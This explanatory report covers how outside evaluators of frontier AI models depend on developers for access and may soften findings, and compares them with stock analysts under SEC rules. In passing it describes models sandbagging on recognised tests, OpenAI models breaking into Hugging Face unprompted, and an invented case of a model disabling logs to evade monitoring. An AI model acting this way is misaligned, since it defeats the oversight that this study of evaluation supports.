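# Access Dependence and Self-Censorship Among Evaluators of Frontier AI Models

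## Who tests frontier models, and why their access can be taken away

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that develop these models test them before release, and several also give access to outside evaluators, including nonprofits, businesses and government institutes. The evaluators look for abilities and tendencies that could do serious harm, such as the ability to break into computer networks or help someone make biological weapons, or a tendency to deceive the people overseeing the model. Outside reports matter because developers have an interest in favorable results for their own models. But most evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and the developer can refuse next time.

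### Evaluations and evaluators

An evaluation is a structured test of a model, or an expert check of the evidence behind a claim about it. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many early evaluations prompted the model as a chatbot user would. Evaluators now also give a model a computer, tools and a long task, and record how far it gets. Outsiders sometimes review a company's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how this worked for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. The company ran the expensive experiments itself to learn whether a malicious actor could retrain the models for biological or cyber attacks, and had outside assessors criticise its methods and results.

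Two private organisations do much of the outside testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. It started under a nonprofit sponsor and in January 2026 became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated mission.

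The British government tests frontier models through the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the US government through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce's standards agency, NIST. In May 2026 CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Similar arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024.

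### Why the public product is sometimes not enough

Evaluators don't need permission to test models that anyone can download, such as those from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. METR has evaluated both without involving their makers, but such cases are the minority. Of the fifteen model evaluation reports METR lists from March 2023 to September 2026, it marks three "No company involvement", all on DeepSeek or Qwen models. The other twelve, on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, were partnerships.

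*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems that arise when testers have only the commercial product. If the model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. Query limits can leave too few results for sound statistics. The test also comes late, because customers already have access to any dangerous capability it uncovers. Developers can deal with the safeguards problem by lending evaluators a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers any request, however harmful.

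Current models often reason in writing before they answer, and this text, the chain of thought, can show that a model has recognised a test and decided to do badly on it. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, described this worry to 80,000 Hours: a model that produces 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before it responds has ample room to notice that it is taking one of METR's published tests and to play down its abilities. A tester who sees only the final answer may mistake the poor score for the model's real ability. OpenAI gave several organisations direct access to GPT-5's chain of thought so that they could look for this behaviour.

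Other questions concern how the model was trained. If a model behaves well in every test, training may have removed a bad tendency or only taught the model not to show it, and the two can look the same from outside. METR has proposed that outsiders examine whether a developer's training suppresses evidence of worse problems, which would require records that customers never see. Apollo Research argues that an independent reviewer could read such sensitive material and report only the conclusion, giving the developer credibility without revealing its secrets.

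Some problems also start long before release. During safety testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with no human directing them. That September, Apollo Research argued that tests of the finished version could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development. UK AISI has likewise said that a better schedule would test a model throughout its life, including when it overtakes the previous best model during training. Evaluators need more from the developer to run earlier and deeper tests.

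### Permission or a right of entry

Nearly all pre-release testing of frontier models depends on voluntary access, which a developer grants by choice and may narrow, delay or end without breaking a law. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely control what outsiders assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public sees. They belong to evaluation organisations and argue for stronger institutions, but people who have done the testing describe the situation similarly. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said of the companies that "you have to stay on their good side."

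Developers also control the conditions testers work under. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks, and researchers often share a single connection with other testers and soon hit its usage limits. Chan attributed these shortages to the fact that developers grant access voluntarily. That is probably only part of the explanation, since developers are also racing one another to market and large tests have become very expensive.

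Government institutes are in much the same position, whatever their mandates. CAISI tests models under agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that its older agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, "have been renegotiated" to match the Trump administration's priorities. According to Cybersecurity Dive, NIST said it hoped the partnerships would spur "voluntary product improvements", wording that an agency with inspection powers would not normally use.

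A developer can also withdraw from an assessment partway through. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The four companies shared unreleased models and their raw reasoning. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each could drop out silently, for any reason, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.

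Developers have real reasons to keep this control. An evaluator with a helpful-only model holds a tool that could assist a cyberattack. Some kinds of technical access let a skilled outsider work out a model's size and design, which would interest competitors, and an evaluator that serves several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Preparing secure access also takes staff away from other work. Charnock and colleagues, who want more access for evaluators, accept that all these risks are real and think technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably manage them. Evaluators take the concern seriously too. METR (2026) restricts information about an unreleased model, including whose it is, to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it only by codename. After incidents in third-party cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI had good reason to review how it agrees their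 scope and handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, but the decision to do so, announced in August 2026, was still the company's alone.

Unlike an evaluator whose access a developer can withdraw, an inspector with a legal right of entry does not need the firm's permission. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, can order a "skilled person" review, in which an independent expert examines a firm's activities at the firm's expense. A firm that dislikes the findings cannot refuse the regulator's next review.

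Frontier AI has little that compares. After the Hugging Face break-in, Common Dreams reported, two experts wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident "did so at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent." They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony.

From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Because developers will commission the audits themselves, an individual auditor could still lose the client. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving qualified outside evaluators adequate access, but the code does not specify what that means in practice. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI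 each pledged to embed evaluators inside the company, which would give evaluators deeper access but no right to it.

### What can happen to a finding

An evaluator is access-dependent when its future work requires the continued consent of the developer it reports on. This dependence could lead the evaluator to soften a finding, by reporting it later, more mildly, more vaguely or less prominently than the evidence warrants, or to withhold it, by leaving it out of the published report.

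Suppose an evaluator gets six days with an unreleased model and has it attack a mock company network forty times. The public might then read any of the following.

| Version | Text in the published report |
|---|---|
| Full | Without human help, the model broke into the network in 9 of 40 attempts. In 3 of those 9 it switched off the activity log, and its written reasoning gave avoiding detection as the purpose. The developer's monitoring raised no alarm in any of the 3. |
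| Softened | The model showed some ability to complete multi-step security tasks in a test setting. A few runs included unexpected changes to system settings, which may merit further study. |
| Withheld | Without human help, the model broke into the network in 9 of 40 attempts. |

Every sentence in the table is true of the invented test. The softened version at least gives an attentive reader something to ask about. The last version is precise and even unflattering to the developer, but it gives no sign that the model hid what it had done or that the monitoring failed.

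Evaluators can be cautious without softening their findings. An evaluator who writes that three runs are too few to estimate how often the behaviour occurs is being accurate. An evaluator may also leave out the commands that the model used to disable the log, because they could help an attacker. This protects the public and withholds no finding, as long as the evaluator still reports what the model did.

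Evaluators can soften or withhold findings even if no one has threatened them. A chilling effect is silence caused by fear of a penalty, whether threatened or not. In the invented case, the evaluator might drop the passage about the log simply because it wants to test the developer's next model, which is due in the spring.

When developers re-invite milder evaluators, the published reports become milder overall, even if no evaluator fears losing access or changes its behaviour. This is a selection effect. Suppose a developer works with ten evaluators, five blunt and five mild, and replaces one blunt evaluator with a mild one at each release. After three releases, two blunt evaluators remain, and their share of the reports has fallen from half to a fifth.

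The two effects can be hard to tell apart from outside because both produce mild reports, but they call for different remedies. A developer's credible promise not to punish criticism might reduce a chilling effect, but it would do little if the developer keeps choosing the evaluators it finds easier to work with, perhaps without any thought of what they publish.

### Access and money

Evaluators depend on developers for access whether or not developers pay them. METR accepts no compensation for its assessments and turns away donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction. Apollo Research generally asks the companies it evaluates for a fair market rate, never contingent on the outcome, as set out in its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). If a developer shut both of them out, Apollo would also lose a fee, which another client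 or donor might replace. Both would lose access to the unreleased model, which only the developer can supply.

A reviewer can also have a financial tie to a firm without depending on its permission for access. In Britain, the firm under review pays for the "skilled person", but that person enters on a regulator's order.

In practice, access and payment overlap. METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers, meaning free use of their models, for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. OpenAI counts subsidised model use among the forms of compensation it offers assessors. So an evaluator that takes no fee may still risk losing a subsidy for some of its running costs, as well as its place in the next round of testing, when it criticises a company.

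None of this proves that dependent evaluators soften their findings. An evaluator with a lot to lose can still publish criticism, and a developer can find that criticism useful. OpenAI, for example, changed its gpt-oss experiments after feedback from outside assessors, and published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The open questions are when dependence on a developer's consent changes what the public learns, and what prevents that from happening.

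## Estimating how much an evaluator stands to lose by criticising

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside testers may face implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lead to them losing access to the next model. The paper's contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, and this passage seems to be based more on experience and reasoning than on documented cases. A simple calculation can help show when such pressure would be strong enough to keep a finding out of a report. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

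### A decision to publish

Suppose an evaluator has an unfavourable finding about a developer's model. Let B be the value the evaluator places on publishing it, V the value of all its future access to that developer's models, and p the added chance that publishing ends that access, beyond the chance that it would have ended anyway. The evaluator publishes if

B > pV

Future access comes in rounds, perhaps one for each new model. If a round is worth v, and each later round counts for only a fraction δ of the one before, the future rounds are worth vδ + vδ² + vδ³ and so on, which adds up to

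V = vδ / (1 − δ)

The fraction δ is below 1 partly because people care less about distant benefits, and partly because a developer may cut its testing programme for reasons unrelated to criticism.

If v = 10 and δ = 0.9, then V = 90. If criticism adds a 5% chance of losing access, the expected loss is 0.05 × 90 = 4.5, so the evaluator does not publish a finding worth 4. This happens without any threat, even though publishing would not have affected the evaluator's access 19 times out of 20.

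Now suppose other sources, such as rival developers or models that anyone can download, supply 6 of the 10. The developer can then take away only 4 per round, so V drops to 36, the expected loss drops to 1.8, and the evaluator publishes the same finding.

The result is sensitive to δ. At δ = 0.5, V is only 10 and the expected loss is 0.5, so an evaluator that expects the relationship to end soon has little reason to withhold criticism. A long and stable relationship, which is better for testing, also gives the evaluator more to lose. The result is just as sensitive to p, which the evaluator has to guess. In the first example, the decision changes when p is about 4.4%, and no one can estimate such a risk to within half a percentage point. The calculation is therefore better for comparing situations than for predicting what a particular evaluator will do.

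Real evaluators can also soften a finding, and the calculation suggests that this is the more common temptation. Suppose a softened version keeps three quarters of the finding's value and adds only a 1% chance of losing access, an expected loss of 0.9. Publishing a finding worth 6 in full yields a net gain of 1.5, but softening it yields 4.5 − 0.9 = 3.6, so the evaluator softens it. On these numbers, full publication is the best choice only for findings worth more than 14.4.

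An evaluator can withhold criticism without being selfish. It may value future access because it hopes to catch something worse next year, and may sincerely believe that a minor criticism isn't worth the risk. This reasoning is respectable, but it partly undermines itself, because an evaluator that applies the same rule next year will withhold some of that year's findings too. Future access is then worth less to the public than the evaluator assumes.

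### How re-invitation changes the average report

The selection effect can also be calculated for a hypothetical group of five candid evaluators, who each publish 60% of their unfavourable findings, and five mild ones, who each publish 30%. After each round, the developer re-invites half the candid evaluators and all the mild ones, and replaces nobody. The last column assumes that each evaluator makes ten unfavourable findings per round.

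| | Candid evaluators | Mild evaluators | Average share published | Unfavourable findings published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 5 | 45% | 45 |
| After one round | 2.5 | 5 | 40% | 30 |
| After two rounds | 1.25 | 5 | 36% | 22.5 |

The fractions are averages over many such cases. The average gradually falls towards 30%, the mild group's rate. The number of published findings falls faster, halving in two rounds, because fewer evaluators are looking.

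Candid evaluators may also drop out by themselves, by turning down restrictive terms that milder ones accept, which would produce the same numbers.

How much the public loses depends on whether several evaluators can see the same problem. If all ten of the original evaluators found the same flaw and decided independently whether to publish it, the chance that none would do so is about 1 in 580. But developers tend to divide the work among evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) details OpenAI's agreements of November 2026, which give each of four outside organisations its own focus. For example, Apollo Research looks for covert subversion, while METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This uses scarce experts efficiently, but it means that only one outside organisation will see some flaws.

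Outsiders could distinguish selection from fear by following individual evaluators over several years. If each evaluator's reports stay as blunt as before while the list of invited evaluators changes, selection is the more likely cause. But the list is often incomplete, and Brundage and colleagues found that system cards, the documents developers publish about new models, sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them.

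### From scarce access in 2024 to deep access in 2026

Evaluators had much less private access to lose two years ago. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. Going by what was public in 2024, it seems to have had no special access in the year or so after that. Google DeepMind had given the UK institute only minimal access to a model before release. It had also let some outside groups test Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks and turn its safety filters down or off. Little other access was publicly known.

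Many people in the field nonetheless believed that METR had standing arrangements with the big developers. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* corrected this, explaining that the early work had consisted of informal pilots, for which companies gave some non-public access and compute credits. METR was also still talking to companies about working as a third-party evaluator. V should therefore include access an evaluator hopes to gain, because an evaluator seeking access may be as careful about criticising developers as one afraid of losing it.

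According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators still had only ordinary users' access at the end of 2025, and a select few had more. Access for those few deepened quickly in 2026. Four developers opened their internal models to METR early in the year. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". Under the November agreements with OpenAI, a six-person team from Apollo Research is to work inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

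Deeper access raises v in the calculation. If v doubles from 10 to 20 and nothing else changes, the expected loss from criticism doubles from 4.5 to 9. Deeper access should also turn up more important findings, and the evaluator would still publish one worth 12. But it would no longer publish a finding worth 6, which it would have published when the expected loss was 4.5.

### Questions to ask about a real evaluator

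Outsiders can't observe B, p or V, but they can often find out the things that drive them.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How many developers does the evaluator work with? | Other partners replace part of what one developer can take away, unless they follow its lead. |
| What could it still do without private access? | The more useful its work on public models, the smaller v is. |
| Who can end the arrangement, and would anyone notice? | A developer that can leave quietly risks less by punishing a critic, which raises p. |
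| How much of its computing comes free from developers? | Free computing adds to v and can touch all of the evaluator's research. |
| What is its reputation for candour worth? | A valuable reputation raises the return on publishing and the cost of being caught holding back. |

The number of developers an evaluator works with can understate how much it would lose by criticising one of them. METR has worked with five developers on pilot risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR's *Updates* page lists eight single-company assessments between January and early November 2026, six concerning Anthropic and two OpenAI, so METR would lose far more than a fifth of this work if it lost Anthropic. The loss also depends on how the other developers would react. METR could lose several partners at once if they took the criticism as a sign that it was troublesome, or might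 lose none if they enjoyed seeing a rival criticised.

Evaluators differ in how much of their work they could do without private access. One that mainly tests the capabilities of released models could continue with commercial access, though its work would come later and be less thorough. One that studies training runs or a company's internal monitoring would have almost nothing to study. Evaluators that specialise in these internal matters are therefore the most dependent on access, whatever their size or funding.

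The developer is nearly always the one who can end the arrangement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) flatly says that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there. That describes the formal position fairly, but it leaves open what Anthropic would lose by revoking that authority.

How much a developer loses by dropping a critical evaluator depends on whether people find out. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators almost always work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without saying who did them, so a reader could not tell if it had dropped one of its testers. Evaluators also keep quiet, for good security reasons. METR's confidentiality policy, for example, covers its relationships with developers. Fixed terms make it even easier to drop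 an evaluator quietly, because a developer can let a four-month project lapse without cancelling anything. Anyone assessing an evaluator's independence should ask whether it is allowed to announce that an arrangement has ended and say why.

Some developers can also stop a report without ending the relationship. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the METR team changed none of its conclusions. Where a developer has such a right, a low risk of losing access is weak evidence that a damaging finding would be published.

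Free computing is easy to overlook because it doesn't look like income. AVERI, a nonprofit that audits frontier developers, refuses cash from those companies and their executives. But MINT Research reports that it accepts credits for using models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. Spreading the credits over six suppliers limits what any one of them could take away.

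*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful test of whether a provider can withdraw a resource at its own discretion. The paper treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. In its study of twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data or model access behind them never had more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the paper's definition of independence. Few of these teams were in the position of METR or Apollo Research, but the distinction between grants and credits still applies to such evaluators.

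An evaluator that loses free usage of public models can pay for it instead. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which could presumably cover a good deal of that usage.

The table leaves out personal stakes. An evaluator's staff may have careers to protect, as stock analysts did, or friends at the company they are assessing. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Kalkar and colleagues note that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies. Even an organisation with six partners and its own computing could employ people who are reluctant to embarrass a former colleague.

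### What punishment and softness cost

Developers also stand to lose something if they cut off a critical evaluator. They want outside testing partly because people discount what a company says about its own products. Anthropic shows evaluators material that it can't publish, so that they can report on the risks to the public. This works only if readers trust the evaluators, and a company known to drop its critics would lose that trust.

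The same method applies to a developer's decision, again with invented numbers. Suppose dropping a critic spares the developer embarrassment worth 3 but loses it 20 in public trust if the reason gets out. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 2, so the developer gains by dropping the critic. With a 50% chance, the expected loss is 10, so the developer does better to keep the critic. Only the chance of exposure differs between the two cases, so a right to announce the end of an arrangement, which raises that chance, may protect an evaluator better than a developer's general goodwill.

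Scarcity helps evaluators too. Brundage and colleagues estimated at the start of 2026 that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on frontier safety evaluation at specialised nonprofits and government institutes. A developer that fell out with one of the best-known groups would struggle to find an equally credible replacement. Growth in the field would put more people to work looking for flaws, but it will weaken this protection by making each evaluator easier to replace. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to several other organisations.

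A reputation for candour is valuable to an evaluator, and softening a finding could damage it. In the first example, the finding was worth 4, slightly less than the expected loss of 4.5. If publishing it also improved the evaluator's reputation by more than 0.5, the evaluator would publish.

METR had a great deal of access at stake in November 2026, when it released two reports on Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An evaluator that depends heavily on a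 company for access can therefore still publish statements the company may not welcome. These statements may have been relatively safe to make, since METR had secured the right to disclose redactions in advance and its overall verdict on the risk was reassuring.

An evaluator's reputation protects the public only if readers can eventually tell which evaluators were lenient. Kalkar and colleagues recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and if one agency refused a top rating, the bank could go to another. The ratings did not reflect the risk, yet investors relied on them until the housing market collapsed. Lenient agencies stayed useful to the banks as long as investors could not see the leniency. Leniency is similarly hard to detect in AI evaluations when readers can't repeat the tests. If customers can find a flaw within a week of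 release, they will expose an evaluator that missed or hid it, but if the flaw is visible only in the training records, the evaluator may never be exposed.

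## What stock analysts did when companies controlled access

Stock analysts once depended on companies much as evaluators now depend on AI developers. They valued private talks with executives, who could refuse to meet if they disliked an analyst's published opinions. Researchers have been able to measure how this dependence affected analysts' work by comparing their earnings forecasts with the figures companies later reported.

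### What executives had to offer

A sell-side analyst works for a brokerage, a firm that trades shares for investors. The analyst studies a group of companies, forecasts their earnings and advises investors whether to buy, hold or sell their shares. Brokerages want accurate forecasters because large investors listen to them and trade more through the firm, as Ke and Yu (2006) explain in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*.

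In the 1990s, companies often gave selected analysts and large investors advance notice of quarterly sales or earnings, either individually or on conference calls closed to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described this practice in its proposed rule, *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (1999). Analysts could use the advance notice to improve their forecasts. The law did little to prevent such disclosures. In *Dirks v. SEC*, the Supreme Court had held that an insider who passed on information acted improperly only if he gained something personally, and many people thought this protected executives who briefed analysts.

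Executives could also shut out critical analysts. In the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006), accounting researcher Dawn Matsumoto listed some methods: barring analysts from meetings, ignoring their phone calls, cancelling appointments and refusing to answer their questions on conference calls. An outsider would struggle to prove that any one of these was a punishment, since executives are often busy.

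### Accepting some bias for better information

Jennifer Francis and Donna Philbrick argued in 1993 that analysts made optimistic forecasts to stay on good terms with management. They studied Value Line, an independent research publisher whose analysts forecast companies' earnings while the firm ranked their stocks separately. The forecasts were more optimistic for companies whose stocks ranked poorly, as if to make up for rankings that would annoy their managers.

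Terence Lim showed in 2001 that this kind of optimism could even make forecasts more accurate. An analyst's expected squared error is

bias² + variance

The bias is how far the forecasts are too high or too low on average, and the variance measures how widely the errors scatter around that average. Suppose an analyst without access is right on average, but the forecasts have a standard deviation (typical scatter) of 10 cents a share. The expected squared error is 0² + 10² = 100. If private talks cut the standard deviation to 8 cents, but the analyst must forecast 4 cents too high to keep getting them, the expected squared error is 4² + 8² = 80. It stays below 100 as long as the bias is less than 6 cents.

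Access is worth less when a company's earnings are easy to predict. If access reduced the scatter only from 3 cents to 2.4, the analyst would accept at most 1.8 cents of bias. The theory therefore predicts more optimism where earnings are hard to forecast. Lim found that analysts' actual forecasts were consistent with his model, although Ke and Yu note that later research questioned another study linking optimism to unpredictable earnings.

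### Forecasts that managers could beat

Other researchers thought managers preferred low forecasts, which are easier to beat. Ke and Yu tested whether managers wanted high forecasts early in the year and low ones late. Companies usually let executives sell their shares only after an earnings announcement. An executive planning to sell therefore benefits if the company beats the latest forecasts, because that lifts the share price. The executive also benefits if analysts then make optimistic forecasts for the following year.

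Ke and Yu's main data covered 7,871 analysts from January 1983 to June 2000, with 228,904 combinations of analyst, company and year. They compared each analyst's first and last forecasts for the year with the earnings the company later reported. They also ranked analysts following the same company by the accuracy of their last forecasts.

| First forecast | Last forecast | Share of cases | Accuracy, compared with the bottom row | Risk of job loss, compared with the bottom row |
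|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | Correct or too low | 26% | Higher | Lower |
| Too high | Too high | 34% | Lower | No clear difference |
| Correct or too low | Correct or too low | 31% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Correct or too low | Too high | 9% | – | – |

Only the pattern in the top row, which managers would be expected to like, was associated with both greater accuracy and greater job security. Forecasts that followed it scored about 6.5 points higher for accuracy than the rest on a 100-point scale. For a company followed by 21 analysts, roughly the average in the data, that is a rise of just over one place in the ranking.

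The link with job security was also modest. By Ke and Yu's measure, about 15% of analysts lost their jobs each year. Analysts who used the pattern for an additional quarter of the companies they covered were about one percentage point less likely to lose theirs. The measure is rough because it counts anyone who moved from a large brokerage to a small one or disappeared from the database as having lost their job, including some who may have left for better work.

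Both links were generally stronger at companies where insiders sold a lot of shares and where earnings were hard to predict. This supports the idea that managers exchanged information for useful forecasts. However, the extra effect was statistically significant when Ke and Yu compared the top quarter of companies with the rest, but not when they used continuous measures. They also caution that they found only associations, which could have other explanations.

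Analysts who used the pattern tended to be more experienced, work for larger brokerages and appear on *Institutional Investor* magazine's All-Star list. Managers have the most to gain when influential analysts issue forecasts they like, so a strong reputation may both attract and discourage such bargains.

Ke and Yu warn that studies of long-serving analysts can give a distorted picture because less accommodating analysts were more likely to disappear. This resembles the selection effect among AI evaluators, except that brokerages did the selecting, perhaps without knowing why some analysts had become less accurate.

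### What happened after a downgrade

Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, looked for the punishment more directly. They compared analysts' relative accuracy in forecasting earnings before and after roughly 20,000 stock recommendations made from September 1993 to June 2002. If managers gave more information to analysts who praised the company, those analysts' relative accuracy should have improved.

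Before the SEC's reform of October 2000, the forecasts of analysts who upgraded a stock improved significantly more than those of analysts who downgraded it. After the reform, Chen and Matsumoto found no statistical evidence of a difference.

The change after the reform favours the explanation that managers had been withholding information. Analysts might also lose interest in a stock they have downgraded and put less work into the next forecast, which would produce the same gap without any punishment, but that should have continued after the reform. The later evidence is weaker because it covers only about 20 months of a study lasting almost nine years, so a smaller gap could have gone undetected.

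### Banking fees as a rival explanation

Many brokerages belonged to investment banks, which earned fees by helping companies sell shares. A favourable report might help the bank win this business, so its analysts had a reason to please a company's managers even if they learned nothing from those managers. In 2003 US regulators reached a record settlement with the ten largest securities firms over such conflicts of interest.

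To separate the two motives, Ke and Yu compared analysts at banks that regularly led share offerings with analysts at brokerages that had earned nothing from investment banking between 1980 and 2002. The links with accuracy and job security appeared in both groups and were no stronger at the banks, so banking fees can't explain the whole result, though they may have contributed at the banks. The Value Line analysts studied by Francis and Philbrick also had no investment bank to please.

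Conrad, Cornell and colleagues (2006), in *How Do Analyst Recommendations Respond to Major News?*, studied recommendations after large share price changes. After accounting for banking relationships, they still concluded that analysts were reluctant to downgrade. This reluctance could reflect a fear of losing access or a wish not to upset clients who own the shares.

The 2003 settlement makes it harder to judge the SEC's reform from later data. Chen and Palmon point out that the SEC's rule restricted private information from companies, while the settlement targeted conflicts of interest within the securities firms. Either could explain a change in analysts' behaviour between 1999 and 2005. Chen and Matsumoto's data avoid this problem because they end before the settlement.

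### What Regulation Fair Disclosure forbids

The SEC's reform, Regulation Fair Disclosure, took effect on 23 October 2000. In the final version of *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the SEC said it wanted to stop managers from treating information as "a commodity to be used to gain or maintain favor" with analysts and investors. Nearly 6,000 people and organisations commented on the proposal, most of them individual investors who supported it. Knowledge at Wharton reported that securities firms objected strongly, because the rule would undermine the special access that made their analysts' reports valuable to clients.

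The rule applies when a company gives important nonpublic information to market professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it. If the disclosure is intentional, the company must publish the same information at the same time. If it is accidental, the company must publish within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. An executive who privately tells an analyst that earnings will be above, below or even equal to forecasts has probably broken the rule.

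Executives may still speak to analysts in private. They may also give an analyst a minor fact, even if the analyst can combine it with other information to reach a conclusion that would matter to investors. The SEC wanted to leave room for skilled research, but this also left managers with useful information to offer analysts in private.

According to the eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, which gives the text in force in July 2026, the rule has three exceptions:

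- disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of trust, such as its lawyers and accountants
- disclosures to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential
- certain communications about registered share offerings.

A fourth exception, for credit rating agencies that publish their ratings, ended in 2010.

### How the SEC enforced it

Only the SEC can enforce the rule, and investors can't sue a company merely for breaking it. The SEC must show that an executive knew the information was important and not public, or was reckless in not knowing.

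The SEC has brought few cases under the rule. When it sued the telecommunications company AT&T in 2021, LexBlog counted fourteen earlier actions. The SEC had filed all but one of them as settlements. The exception was its case against the software company Siebel Systems, which Judge Daniels dismissed in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Siebel Systems, Inc.* (2005). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's summary of the case (2005) quotes him criticizing the SEC for applying the rule "in an overly aggressive manner".

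The AT&T case involved the kind of late pessimism that Ke and Yu had studied. The SEC alleged that executives privately called analysts to get them to lower their revenue forecasts, so that AT&T would not appear to miss expectations. The analysts cut their forecasts substantially, and the average fell to just below the revenue AT&T then reported. The company agreed to pay $6.25 million, which the SEC (2022) called the largest penalty ever in such a case, and three executives agreed to pay $25,000 each. Bloomberg Law's *AT&T to Pay $6 Million to SEC Over Private Calls to Analysts* (2022) reported that none of them admitted or denied the allegations.

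Enforcement seems to have affected what managers did in private. Ali, Durney and colleagues (2025), in *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts*, studied private meetings before and after the SEC lost the Siebel case, which left the rule's wording unchanged but gave managers less reason to fear it. They found that selective disclosure increased afterwards, and concluded that the increase probably included both forbidden information and minor facts that the rule allows.

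### Favours that survived the reform

Many companies now let the public listen to their earnings calls, where executives discuss results and take analysts' questions. But executives can still choose who asks. Being chosen is useful because an analyst can ask for the one fact missing from their own research, and rivals who hear the answer may not see why it matters.

Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of management discrimination among analysts during earnings conference calls*, examined call transcripts from 2002 to 2005, after the reform. Analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to ask a question. Analysts who downgraded a company also lost some of their access to its calls. Enthusiastic analysts may volunteer more questions, so these results alone don't prove that managers were rewarding them.

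*Casting Conference Calls* provides further evidence that managers deliberately chose which analysts to call on. Companies that called disproportionately on bullish analysts later had more disappointing earnings and more often had to restate their accounts. There would be little reason to expect this if bullish analysts had simply volunteered more often. A trading strategy based on the difference between these companies and others earned abnormal returns of up to 1.49% a month. An earlier version of the study, *Playing Favorites*, gives the example of Sealed Air. Eleven analysts covered the company, but it let only a few take part in its April 2007 call.

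Investor conferences were another surviving channel. Brokerages organise these events and invite companies to attend, which gives the host's analysts access to executives. Green, Jame and colleagues (2014), in *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research*, found that hosts' analysts issued more accurate earnings forecasts than analysts at other brokerages. Share prices also moved more when hosts' analysts changed a recommendation, especially in the days after a conference. This timing suggests that access played a part, because hosts employing better analysts would not explain it.

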